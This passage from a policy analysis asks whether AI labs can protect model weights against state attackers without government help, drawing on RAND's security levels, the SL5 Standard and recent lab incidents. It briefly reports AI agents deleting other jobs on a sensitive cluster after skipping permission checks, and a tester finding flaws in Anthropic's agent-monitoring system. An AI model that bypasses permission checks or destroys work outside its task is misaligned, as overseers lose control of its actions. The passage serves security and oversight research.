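In the earlier example, an attacker with a 5 per cent chance per attempt had about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. With 20 independent attempts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. To keep it below 10 per cent over 20 attempts, the lab would have to cut the chance per attempt tenfold, to about 0.5 per cent. These numbers are illustrative.

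An "attempt" in this example is one try within a long campaign, such as approaching another employee or breaking into another supplier. It is smaller than an OC5 operation, since even a leading state runs only a handful of those.

The result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If the 5 per cent were instead the chance that the lab has a fatal weakness that any attempt would find, twenty attempts would have the same 5 per cent chance of success as one. Real campaigns fall between these cases, depending on what each side learns. A lab that catches a failed attempt can close that route and check for similar ones. But most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, according to RAND, so attackers can often learn from failures that the lab never notices.

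Stealing weights usually takes several steps, which helps the lab because the attacker must succeed at all of them. RAND's scores cover only one step at a time. If a theft needs five steps and the attacker has only one method for each, with an 80 per cent chance of working, the whole theft has a 33 per cent chance of success. A top state is more likely to have alternatives at each step, so one failure need not end the operation.

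### Why independent layers matter more than many layers

The usual defence against unknown attack tools is to use several layers of security. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even after all the others had failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and the system fails the test if any layer does.

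Suppose, again only as an illustration, that each layer stops 70 per cent of attacks. Eight independent layers would let through 0.3⁸ of them, or about 0.007 per cent. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that all eight share a flaw that lets the attacker through, the chance of a breach rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.3⁸, or about 2 per cent, roughly 300 times as high.

| Number of layers | Attacks that get through, no shared flaw | Attacks that get through, 2% chance of a shared flaw |
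|---|---|---|
| 2 (as at SL3) | 9% | 10.8% |
| 4 (as at SL4) | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 8 (as at SL5) | 0.007% | 2.0% |
| 16 | almost none | 2.0% |

A lab is safer with four layers of defense that have no flaw in common than with 16 layers that all share one. Once a shared flaw is the main danger, adding more layers barely helps.

Layers of defense share flaws when they depend on the same things. Eight security products may run on the same operating system or trust the same administrator. Experts told RAND that even well-defended systems may give a few people, for example in operations or the legal department, emergency access to every encryption key. An attacker who bribes or deceives one of them can bypass many layers at once. SL5 therefore bans any way of recovering a lost key, even though the lab could then lose data permanently.

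The later SL5 design by Thiergart and colleagues applies the same principle to connections between sites by using encryption devices from two suppliers. It also physically limits how fast data can leave the most sensitive area, and this limit should hold even if other measures fail.

A lab can choose different suppliers, but it may not know whether they use the same chip, the same open-source code or the same compromised subcontractor. In the example, the lab could reduce the 2 per cent only by finding what the layers share and removing it.

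### What SL5 requires

SL5 includes everything from the lower levels and adds measures that few companies would otherwise consider, the most important of which is isolation. RAND gives labs two ways to store the weights, one of which is on a network with no connection to the outside world. No more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave that network each month, and several people have to review and approve every transfer.

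At that rate, a thief would need 20 months to steal a one-terabyte model, even if the reviewers missed everything. But RAND also advises labs to assume that a thief could succeed with a tenth of the data or less, since a compressed or partial copy might still work. That would take at most two months.

The other option is to keep the weights in tamperproof devices that can run and adjust the model but cannot output its weights. RAND expected labs to use such devices for any model that serves customers, but it knew of none that existed. Until someone builds one, a lab can follow RAND's isolation plan only by not offering the model to customers.

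Isolation is also hard to maintain. Many classified networks run automatic tests for accidental links to the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year.

The table shows the main SL5 measures and the part that RAND gives to government in each.

| Area | What SL5 requires | Government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of weights | An isolated network, or tamperproof devices that cannot output the weights | Specialist guidance on tamperproofing |
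| Software | Built in-house, or developed or recommended by an extremely reliable source | One possible source |
| Hardware | Developed in-house, or continuously vetted and recommended by a highly reliable source | Could supply a short list of trusted providers |
| Sites and systems | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information in its most restricted category | Consultation on the full specifications; no accreditation needed |
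| Physical security | Armed guards, frequent equipment inspections, and nobody alone with the system | None stated |
| People | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for senior officials and staff with sensitive access | None stated, though at SL4 RAND wants help from counterintelligence agencies "if possible" |
| Overall design | Eight independent layers | None stated |

In this list, government mainly advises. RAND does not ask it to run the lab, own the data centre or certify the result. The software and hardware requirements come closest to being impossible for a company to meet alone. A lab could in principle develop everything in-house, but developing its own AI chips would mean entering one of the world's most difficult industries. Otherwise it needs a source that knows which suppliers a foreign state has compromised, and RAND gives the national-security community as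 an example.

Several of these measures would also slow the lab's work considerably. RAND's experts argued most about the ones they expected to have this effect.

### What RAND concluded about SL5

RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that realizing "all SL5 measures" will "likely" require help from the national security community. This conclusion, which Anthropic quoted in 2026, is narrower than the claim that no company can be safe without the government.

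The remark about impossibility applies to governments too. RAND did not think that anyone could use off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, so some of the equipment on its list still had to be developed. But RAND had left out measures that needed novel research, so most of the remaining work was engineering. "Currently" meant mid-2024, and part of the problem was serving customers from a protected model. A lab willing to keep its model offline would have an easier task.

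RAND's remark about assistance refers to completing the whole list, so a lab might manage most of the measures alone and need help with a few. Nobody knows how much the missing ones would matter, because the experts agreed more about what belonged on the list than about which measures mattered most. "Likely" also leaves room for a company to find private substitutes, and "assistance" could mean as little as a list of trusted suppliers. RAND's conclusion therefore gives qualified support to the middle form of the claim and none to the strong form.

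A lab might also reach SL5 without some of the measures on RAND's list, because RAND defines the level by the attacks that a system can withstand. RAND offers the list as a benchmark, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and accepts that the best arrangement for a particular organization may differ. But a lab that left out some of the measures would find it hard to prove that it had reached SL5.

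RAND's report mainly covers what AI companies can do for themselves and excludes government action from its scope. It does not compare kinds of assistance or examine whether any would be enough. The report is therefore better evidence that SL5 is hard to reach than that partnership would enable a lab to reach it.

Nevo went further in a later proposal for IFP, writing that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top state. He thought a secure enough data centre was "unlikely to happen without US government support". Part of his reasoning is that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state planted a hidden weakness for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits would not suffer. Like Ladish's argument about incentives, this may explain why a company would not pay for SL5, but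 not why it could not build it.

### How far RAND's experts disagreed

RAND's conclusions combine the views of optimists, who thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, and pessimists, who thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

The experts RAND asked disagreed most about the kinds of attack at which states are strongest. They gave similar scores for ordinary digital attacks, but their answers about physical access, suppliers and human agents varied widely. They disagreed especially about whether attackers have access to large numbers of zero-days. That is a problem for the attacker-advantage argument, since one of its main premises is that attackers have a large supply of them.

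Experts also disagreed about defences. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Limits on how fast data can leave a system were just as controversial. Some thought they were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it.

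Public evidence cannot settle these disputes. RAND collected hundreds of real examples of successful attacks, some of them against organizations that had invested heavily in security, such as US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. These cases make it hard to believe that good commercial practice stops every attacker. But a list of successful attacks leaves out the failed attacks, so it cannot show how often strong defences succeed.

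The pessimists' view is as much an argument against partnership as against private defence, because it applies equally to cleared staff and a government-owned data centre. A government might still deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, and a lab might still limit the damage from a stolen copy, but neither would protect the weights.

The experience of other industries gives some support to the view that a company on its own would lose. RAND cites a 2023 US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt American critical infrastructure, and infers that the requirements and resources in those sectors are not enough to keep foreign states out consistently. Anthropic asked that same year for advanced AI to be treated similarly to critical infrastructure.

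A milder pessimist might say that defences can't stop an OC5 operation but can make it take more resources. A state that can run only a few of these operations would then have to give up more of its other targets to attack a lab, and might decide not to. Government help could therefore be worthwhile even if it never made a lab secure. But this would support only the weak form of the claim, and a lab might get some of the same benefit by spending more on its own defences.

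## How well protected are the labs now, and how far could they get alone?

The most direct public evidence about the labs' security is a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026. Two unnamed people told the newspaper that reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which is meant to keep out criminals but not states.

### How reliable are the December ratings?

The ratings are second-hand. Faisal summarizes the newspaper's report and notes that Reuters could not verify it. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND made them without access to the company's internal systems. That is a good reason to doubt the rating's precision, since a lab's level depends on details that companies don't publish, such as who can reach an encryption key in an emergency. But it doesn't show that the rating is too low, because an outside reviewer can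 miss weaknesses as easily as strengths.

Anthropic's own statements also suggest a level near SL3. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, Anthropic wrote that its protections for model weights cover cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It called sophisticated insiders, and states that attack with a series of new zero-days, "out of scope", and said that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop them.

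A company at RAND's SL3 has to withstand some insiders as well as criminals. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, so it may have described a company slightly below SL3, depending on how sophisticated an insider RAND had in mind. There is less public evidence about OpenAI. It comes mainly from the newspaper's sources and from Rosen, the former White House official, who has studied both companies and said on the record that neither fully meets SL3.

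Ladish had guessed in February 2024 that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. If his guess and the new ratings are both about right, the two leading labs have gained less than one level in almost three years. They may have improved more than that suggests, because RAND defines its levels by the attackers a system can withstand, and the attackers have improved too. In November 2025 Anthropic documented a suspected state campaign that used AI to attack autonomously. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes the same method in every class of attacker the company investigated, including lone individuals. Anyone can download tools that reproduce much of it. A lab therefore has to keep strengthening its defences just to stay at SL3.

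*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists three reasons why the company expects the problem to get harder. The company keeps adding computing capacity from different providers, some with weaker security than others. AI models are improving faster than defences are. And stealing the weights becomes more attractive as labs make it harder to copy a model's abilities in other ways, such as distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a large number of another model's answers.

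### Have the labs failed, or not tried?

The December ratings don't show that a lab below SL4 is unable to reach it. That would require evidence that the lab had tried everything available and still fallen short, or that it lacked something necessary that no company can provide.

The ten controls Anthropic lists for protecting its weights are all ordinary commercial measures that don't require government help. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and only approved programs can run. The company also limits how fast data can leave its systems, and staff with powerful cloud accounts must prove who they are every hour. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls but removed those caveats from the public version, so outsiders can't tell how completely it applies the controls.

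Anthropic has chosen to forgo some security even for a model it keeps for its own use. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the August document, describes a "Model 2" that Anthropic does not plan to release. On a company test of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5, the strongest model then available outside the company. Mowshowitz thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad, and objects that Anthropic still protects it only against non-state attackers.

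The usual reason a lab can't keep a model offline is that customers use it. Model 2 has no customers, so Anthropic could move it to an isolated network without losing sales. But Anthropic would lose much of the model's benefit, because researchers use such a model by letting it work on the company's code and computers. Slower research may be a good reason not to isolate it, but no intelligence agency could make that decision easier.

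### Would government help have prevented the known failures?

Anthropic learned of one of the clearest failures in April 2026, when an outsider reported that a few contractors at data-labelling companies, which supply human feedback for training, were using models outside their assigned work. They had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The models they could access included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release.

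The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors could use the model but did not get its weights, though Mowshowitz thinks they might have collected its answers for distillation.

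Anthropic could have found the flaw by testing the platform. The company now writes that its previous risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". An intelligence agency might have warned Anthropic if the contractors had been working for a foreign state, but there is no public sign that they were.

The other known incidents vary more in what might have prevented them.

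| Incident | What went wrong | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors used Mythos Preview | A flaw in a supplier's platform exposed a key | Ordinary security testing |
| AI agents worked unmonitored on a highly sensitive Anthropic cluster and deleted other jobs | Old instructions told them to skip permission checks | Monitoring all staff and blocking unsafe settings |
| Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during tests | Nobody noticed that the tests were connected | Routine checks of the isolation |
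| People applied for jobs at Anthropic under false identities | Applicants can fake documents and histories | Private identity checks; government records could catch more |
| OpenAI had a bug in a meeting room | Someone got a device into the room | Access controls and searches; an agency might identify who planted it |
| A Russian allegedly stalked staff at Palantir, a data-analysis company | A company has no power of arrest | Police and prosecutors |

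Careful management alone could have prevented the first three failures. The second and third also make it seem less likely that labs will soon reach SL5, which relies on isolation and monitoring. Anthropic discovered the unmonitored agents only because they deleted jobs. According to Mowshowitz, it found the unintended internet connections only through a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. Even a perfect list of trusted suppliers from the government would not prevent such a company from connecting the wrong machine to the internet.

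The fourth and fifth incidents are closer to the middle form of the claim. Constantin reports that Anthropic, in the papers for its stock-market listing, said it expects more applicants with false identities and warned that states or competitors could pressure employees after they join. A company can check an applicant's passport and call a former employer, but it can't look up whether the applicant has met a foreign intelligence officer.

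CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Breaking into a company is much easier than copying its weights, which may be protected by many more barriers. But three people with a commercial AI model are far less capable than a state operation, so if they can get in at all, the lab can still improve its security without secret intelligence.

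These cases don't show that ordinary controls are enough. The public hears about failures that companies detect, that outsiders report or that cause visible damage. A competent state would try to avoid all three, so the list omits most cases where government help might matter. A state also has no reason to use a zero-day on a lab it can enter through a contractor's platform. Once a lab fixes its simpler weaknesses, a determined state will turn to more expensive methods, and only then would anyone learn how well the lab can resist them.

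Outside testers, including those who don't work for a government, can find some of the simpler weaknesses before attackers do. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Mowshowitz concludes from the August report that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better than Anthropic's other sources at finding ways past the safeguards on Anthropic's models. That is a different skill from stealing weights, but it supports the weak form of the claim, because a company with strong incentives to find such flaws still missed some that a government team found.

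### What could a company build from the SL5 Standard?

The SL5 Standard, a draft by Thiergart and colleagues from the non-profit SL5 Task Force, is a better test of the middle form of the claim than the labs' present defences. It contains 43 specific requirements, called controls, in ten families, with 2028 or 2029 as the target. A company can check which of them it could not carry out.

The plan is to keep the most valuable material in a small area, tightly limit what can leave it, and control everyone and everything that enters. The limit on outgoing data is physical because an attacker with enough zero-days might be able to change a software limit.

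Suppose the only outgoing link can carry one million bits per second. A one-terabyte model has eight trillion bits, so a thief who controlled every computer inside would need about 93 days to send it out, and the lab could notice in that time. A ten-page description of a new training method might have 240,000 bits and would take a quarter of a second. The limit therefore protects the weights well but does almost nothing to protect know-how, which stays secret only if the people who have it don't share it.

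The draft sets out five tiers of private vetting for staff but leaves open whether they are good enough. Vetting is the part of the standard that most clearly depends on a state. Interviews and monitoring can reveal debts, lies and odd behaviour, but an employee recruited by an attacker may have a clean history and show none of these. Government clearance would not always catch such a person either, so it may be less of an improvement on private vetting than it sounds.

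Buildings are easier. The company approves its own sites, so any lab with enough money and a willing builder could comply. Data links between sites are harder to secure than they look. A company can buy encryption devices from two suppliers, as the draft requires, but if both devices used the same mathematical method, breaking that method would weaken both.

That possibility became more real in December 2026, when the National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), US officials said the threat was neither immediate nor widespread. Spies may nevertheless collect encrypted data now, hoping to read it later. Discoveries that could help them do so are worth stealing even if a lab's weights are safe, and a few pages of mathematics would pass through the slow link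 in less than a second. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have urged organizations to switch to newer encryption standards as soon as possible. A lab can switch without government help, although it depends on outside experts, some of them in government, to judge which methods are sound.

Most of the standard looks like difficult but ordinary engineering and management. It is doubtful that a company alone could vet its staff well enough or know which suppliers a foreign state has compromised, and both are hard to test from outside. A company that met all 43 requirements could prove that it had followed the list, but not that a top state would fail to break in.

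The target date also matters, because Model 2 already exists and a lab that reached SL5 in 2029 would have left several generations of models less well protected. Government help might be more useful for reaching SL5 sooner than for reaching it at all. But nobody has shown how much time it would save, and agencies can also slow a project down.

### How would RAND's secure data centre work?

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a more specialized design for inference, which means running a trained model to answer questions. The facility would protect a model at SL5 while people outside continue to use it, and RAND says proven technology is enough to build one today.

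The design first divides the facility into separate parts, so that an attacker who takes over one does not automatically control the next. For example, one part might receive questions, another run the model and a third send out answers. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the program that reads questions would not get the weights, which are in the part that runs the model.

Data diodes connect such parts through links that can physically carry data in only one direction. An optical diode has a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other, so nothing can send a signal back. An attacker can't reverse the flow by subverting software, as they might with an ordinary firewall, which lets traffic through in both directions and relies on software to decide what is allowed.

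Answers have to leave the facility, however, and a hijacked system might hide pieces of the weights among them, which a diode would not detect. RAND's third element, formally verified protocols for communication between the parts, addresses this risk. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages. To verify it formally, engineers specify exactly what it may and may not do, then prove mathematically that the design meets this specification for every possible input, including those that testers would not think to try.

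Proofs of this kind are practical mainly for small systems, which is why RAND wants minimal components built for a single purpose. It proposes to trace the security requirements from the concept to the circuits. A proof can still fail to protect the weights if the rules are wrong, or if the real chip does something the engineers' description leaves out, such as leaking information through the power it uses. The proof also cannot show that the factory built the chip as designed.

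| Part of the design | What it needs | Does it depend on a state? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | Careful engineering | No |
| One-way links | Equipment that companies already sell | No, if the supplier is trustworthy |
| Verified protocols | Scarce mathematical and engineering skill | No |
| Small purpose-built components | Custom design and a manufacturer | Not for the design; possibly for checking the manufacturer |
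| Restricted physical access | Guards and trusted staff | Partly, for vetting and armed protection |

On this evidence, a government seems more necessary as a customer than as a supplier. Because the facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Most commercial customers want the opposite, so a company might be able to build such a facility but find that only a government would use it.

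RAND's 2024 plan for an isolated network allowed 50 gigabytes of data to leave each month. A 750-word answer takes up about 4.5 kilobytes as plain text, so the limit would permit around 11 million answers a month. That is plenty for an emergency service, but a product with 100 million users could give each of them only one answer about every nine months. The new design could set a higher limit, but sending out more text also gives a thief more places to hide stolen data.

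RAND's 2024 statement that SL5 was not currently possible covered an entire lab and every kind of use. Its new conclusion covers a single type of building with severe restrictions, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Still, the new conclusion weakens the earlier statement, which Anthropic quoted in February 2026 to explain its new policy. Six months later, RAND thought that companies could start building at least one important part of SL5. It recommended detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so "today" means that work can begin, and no attacker has tested the result yet.

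### What does the design leave unprotected?

A secure inference facility protects a model's weights only after they arrive from the training centre, and a thief can steal them there instead. Copies may also exist on backup systems and on the computers where researchers test the model. Securing the inference facility adds little if an identical copy is stored somewhere less secure.

The restrictions that protect the facility also make it a poor place to train models. During training, thousands of chips exchange data continuously and engineers change the software to fix faults. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the model attempts tasks repeatedly and the system adjusts the weights according to the results. Many of those tasks require the model to run programs or use other tools. A lab could perhaps bring training data in through one link and send brief progress reports out through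 another. But it would have to freeze much of its software before training began, and a fault that now takes an hour to fix might take days.

A single final training run might be manageable on those terms, because the lab could do its experiments elsewhere first. Research would be much harder to do under them, because researchers compare many versions of a model, study how they work internally and try unplanned ideas. If every change needed a new proof, the lab would do far less research. If the researchers worked outside the facility, it would not protect their methods.

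The gap matters most for models that help to build their successors. An internal model such as Model 2 is useful partly because of its connections to the lab's systems, which RAND's design would remove. The SL5 Standard addresses such a lab more directly, since Thiergart and colleagues wrote it with automated AI research in mind. But their draft does not show that a lab could meet its requirements while doing research at the usual speed.

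It is not obvious that a government could fill any of these gaps. National laboratories face the same conflict between security and speed, and a state has no secret method for training a model through a one-way link. A government could order every lab to accept the delay, or pay for it, but neither would give the labs an ability they lack.

### Can companies hire the expertise they need?

Labs have begun to gain some of governments' knowledge by recruiting people from intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Constantin reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence to monitor its own staff in "internal risk" roles, and its national security advisory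 council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

Former security officials know how spies approach a target and which warning signs amateurs miss. They can design interviews, train employees and warn a chief executive when a convenient arrangement is dangerous. But they cannot lawfully bring secret files with them or disclose their contents, and their knowledge of current operations goes out of date. A former FBI agent, even one with 24 years' experience, has no power to search a house. Those who join as board members or advisers may also have little to do with daily security, so famous names are weak evidence that a lab is well protected.

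The companies have also tightened security at their offices. OpenAI introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and tougher vetting in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). It sped up this work after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had allegedly learned from ChatGPT's answers. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* describes fingerprint readers, secure entrances and computers with no outside connection at OpenAI's offices. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the Superintelligence Lab's building.

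These measures make it harder for a visitor or a curious colleague to learn secrets. They have less effect on distillation, which requires only access to a model's answers, so most of them would not have stopped the event that helped motivate OpenAI's changes.

Google is the best-known example of a company that rebuilt its security after a state attack. In January 2010 it announced that attackers in China had broken into its systems and stolen intellectual property. Over the following years it stopped treating its office network as safe. Its new system, BeyondCorp, checks the user and the device whenever someone asks for access, wherever they are, so an intruder gains little by getting into the office network. Several of Anthropic's ten controls, such as authorizing individual devices and requiring physical security keys, follow the same idea.

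This is good evidence that a company can make far-reaching changes with its own engineers, but weaker evidence that it can do so entirely alone. The Washington Post reported in February 2010 that Google was arranging for the National Security Agency to help it analyse the attack. How much the agency contributed is not public. Google also had enormous profits and years to do the work, whereas today's labs are changing their systems while adding data centres.

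BeyondCorp deals best with outsiders who use stolen passwords or compromised machines, but an employee with permission to read a file passes its checks. The accused in the Google theft case that Arnold cited was one of the company's own engineers, which suggests that Google could still be vulnerable to insiders after more than a decade of improving its defences.

### Could the labs' own models make up the difference?

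Frontier labs have models that can search software for flaws, which earlier companies lacked. If a lab's model finds a flaw before an attacker uses it, the lab can fix its own code or tell the vendor. Anthropic does this for other people's software through Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical programs in which selected organizations use Mythos models before the public can. A lab can also search the systems around its own weights this way, without needing an agency to tell it where to look.

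If a lab's model can find and fix software flaws, it could reduce the value of a state's large reserve of zero-days, which is one of the main reasons to think a company would lose. Suppose an attacker must get past three products and holds 17 zero-days for each. The lab's model finds and fixes each one with probability *f*, independently of the others. The attacker still gets through if at least one zero-day in every product survives, which has probability (1 − *f*¹⁷)³.

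| Share of flaws that the lab fixes | Chance that the attacker can still get past all three products |
|---|---|
| 50% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 58% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

In this example, a lab that fixes half the flaws gains almost nothing, and one that fixes nine in ten still loses more often than not. Most of the benefit comes from fixing the last few per cent. Real flaws are not independent, though. A model may find all the flaws of a familiar kind and miss the strange ones, which a state's specialists are most likely to have kept.

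Attackers can use the same models. Hacktron's researchers broke into a leading AI company using a rival's product, and a state can add AI to its existing specialists and tools. Nevo's point that defenders act more slowly applies here too, especially if the flaw is in another company's product and the lab has to wait for a fix. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in August 2026 that there was only a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

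A lab has two advantages over most defenders. It can use its newest model on its own systems before anyone else has access, as Anthropic could with Model 2. It also controls much of the code around its weights and can delete what it doesn't need. Those advantages last only as long as its model is better than the attacker's, and they disappear if the attacker steals the model. They also do little about a dishonest employee or a chip altered in the factory, the two threats against which private designs for SL5 are weakest.

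## What can a government supply that a company cannot buy?

A dishonest employee and a chip altered in the factory are both hard for a lab to find because the people responsible are abroad. A government may know about them because it spies on those people. The middle form of the claim depends largely on this kind of help. Six inputs come up repeatedly: classified threat intelligence, background investigations and clearances, cleared facilities, testing by state attack teams, counterintelligence, and legal powers.

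An input supports the middle form only if it has no private substitute, stops attacks that would otherwise succeed, and reaches the lab in time and in a form the lab can use.

### Threat intelligence

An intelligence agency can learn of an attack from the attacker's side, by intercepting messages or recruiting someone involved. Suppose it discovers that a foreign service has paid an engineer at a company that makes network switches. The agency could warn the labs that use those switches, and the labs could replace them before they were used in an attack. Monitoring inside a lab would not reveal the plan at that stage.

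If a government warning is classified, a cleared employee has to read it in a cleared room, then persuade colleagues to replace expensive equipment without telling them why. Agencies can avoid this problem by removing the secret parts, and they sometimes publish the rest. Lotz links to one example, a September 2026 advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. But the details removed to protect a source may be the ones the lab needs.

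Companies such as Google and Strider also produce threat intelligence, using their customers' networks and public records. This makes them good at recognizing tools that somebody has already used, but they cannot lawfully break into a foreign spy agency to learn what it plans to do next.

Even a friendly agency may know less than a lab expects, though, because a state guards its OC5 operations more carefully than any others. The agency may also withhold a warning that could reveal its source. It could even keep quiet about a flaw in the lab's systems so that it can go on exploiting the flaw itself. A lab has no real private substitute for an agency's warnings, but it can't count on receiving them or treat their absence as proof that no attack is under way.

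### Background investigations and clearances

US government investigators can check an applicant's story against criminal and intelligence records, and agencies keep checking for as long as the person holds a clearance. A private employer can interview references and buy credit and court records, but it cannot search the FBI's files. By law, most private employers also may not use lie detectors, and they may not normally reject someone because of national origin.

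Access to government records matters because spies are rare. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, two of whom are spies for a foreign state. A check that catches half of spies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest employees would flag about 41 people, one of them a spy. The lab would have little basis for telling the spy from the other 40. An agency that knows whom foreign intelligence officers have been meeting might be able to do so, though the second spy would still have passed the check.

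Security clearances are an awkward way to get this benefit. The government grants them only to people whose jobs require access to classified information. A lab's weights are not classified, so the lab can't request clearances for everyone who handles them. Non-citizens are generally ineligible, and many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals.

The nuclear industry has a simpler arrangement. Plant operators screen their own workers but submit the workers' fingerprints for an FBI criminal-record check. Nevo cites the nuclear regulator's rules as a precedent for the changes in employment law that screening AI staff might require. A similar scheme would give labs some of the government's information without making anything classified. But someone recruited by a foreign service probably has no criminal record. Intelligence files would be more useful, but agencies are much less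 willing to share them. They could perhaps warn the lab without giving reasons.

### Cleared facilities

Cleared rooms have alarms, strict rules about phones and, where necessary, shielding against stray radio signals. They protect against devices like the one found in OpenAI's meeting room. A company can buy all of this and, as the SL5 Standard proposes, approve its own rooms.

Official approval adds an independent inspection and, more importantly, permission to keep classified material in the room. A lab needs that permission to receive classified warnings, but not to protect its weights. Cleared facilities therefore provide only weak support for the middle form, except as a way to get intelligence.

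### Testing by state attack teams

A government team would agree on limits with the lab and then try to steal the weights, or a harmless file in their place. The best commercial testers can do much of this, and labs can now use their own models to search for flaws. A state team could add methods it has seen foreign intelligence services use and zero-days it has stockpiled.

The second of these is risky for an agency to supply, because using a zero-day against a lab could expose it. The lab's staff may work out what it is and want the vendor to fix it, and the agency would then lose a tool it uses against foreign targets. Agencies would be tempted to hold back their best tools, which would make the test less like the attack it is meant to imitate.

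A lab learns what to repair from a successful break-in, but it learns less from a failed one. Suppose a team tries once a quarter for a year and fails every time. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of four failures is (1 − *p*)⁴, which stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 53 per cent. A year without a break-in is therefore compatible with defences that fail half the time. Even after five such years, or 20 attempts, *p* could be as high as 14 per cent by the same 5 per cent threshold. Testing by the state is valuable mainly for finding weaknesses, because using it to show that a lab had reached SL5 would take a very long time.

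### Counterintelligence

Counterintelligence means finding and thwarting foreign spies. For a lab, it could include an FBI briefing for employees before they travel, or a warning that a friendly recruiter works for a foreign government. The FBI might also ask an employee to pretend to cooperate so that it can learn what the recruiter wants.

There is good evidence that a large company can detect planted applicants in bulk. Amazon has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs there, according to the news site Nextgov (2026). But many such applicants want a salary and apply to numerous companies at once, which makes patterns easier to spot. An OC5 operation might instead place one well-prepared person and have them wait for years.

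A lab can monitor only its own employees, while a government agency can also follow the foreign intelligence officer who handles them. If the officer meets an engineer in a third country, the lab has no lawful way to find out unless the engineer mentions it. A lab's internal risk team can look for unusual downloads or sudden wealth, but a careful spy will avoid both. The state's advantage over a company seems to be largest here and in threat intelligence.

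### Legal powers

Police can search homes, tap phones and make arrests, all with a judge's permission. Governments can also interfere with equipment that attackers are using. In January 2024, the US Justice Department announced that it had used court orders to remove malware from hundreds of American routers that Chinese state hackers were using to hide their activity. A company that did the same to other people's routers would be breaking the law. Companies can't arrest anyone either, though they can sue, and Microsoft has persuaded courts to let it seize internet addresses that hackers were using.

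Governments often use these powers too late to protect weights. In the Google case, prosecutors brought charges in March 2024 over copying that they said began in May 2022. Prosecutors can also charge hackers who live in the attacking state, but the government can rarely arrest them, so the threat of prison is more likely to deter an employee in California than an officer in Beijing.

| Input | How it would reach a lab | What it could stop | Private substitute |
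|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Briefings for cleared staff, or warnings with the secrets removed | Planned operations, compromised suppliers | Partial: firms can track known groups and tools, but not a foreign agency's plans |
| Background investigations and clearances | A sponsored clearance, or a record check for the employer | Applicants with false histories or known foreign ties | Partial: interviews and monitoring, without government records |
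| Cleared facilities | Official approval of a site | Eavesdropping and physical intrusion | Nearly complete for protection, none for receiving secrets |
| State attack teams | Agreed exercises against the lab | Weaknesses that the lab can fix in time | Good for common methods, weak for a state's best ones |
| Counterintelligence | FBI briefings and joint investigations | Recruitment, planted staff | Partial: the lab can watch its staff but not their handlers |
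| Legal powers | Investigation after a report from the lab or an agency | Domestic accomplices, attack equipment within reach of the courts | Very limited: dismissal and civil lawsuits |

Most of what a lab can't buy concerns people and places outside the lab. Inside its own walls, it can buy or build nearly everything except access to government records. That suggests a division of labour in which the company defends the site and the state deals with foreign enemies, as the United States has long done for nuclear power plants.

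### The nuclear precedent

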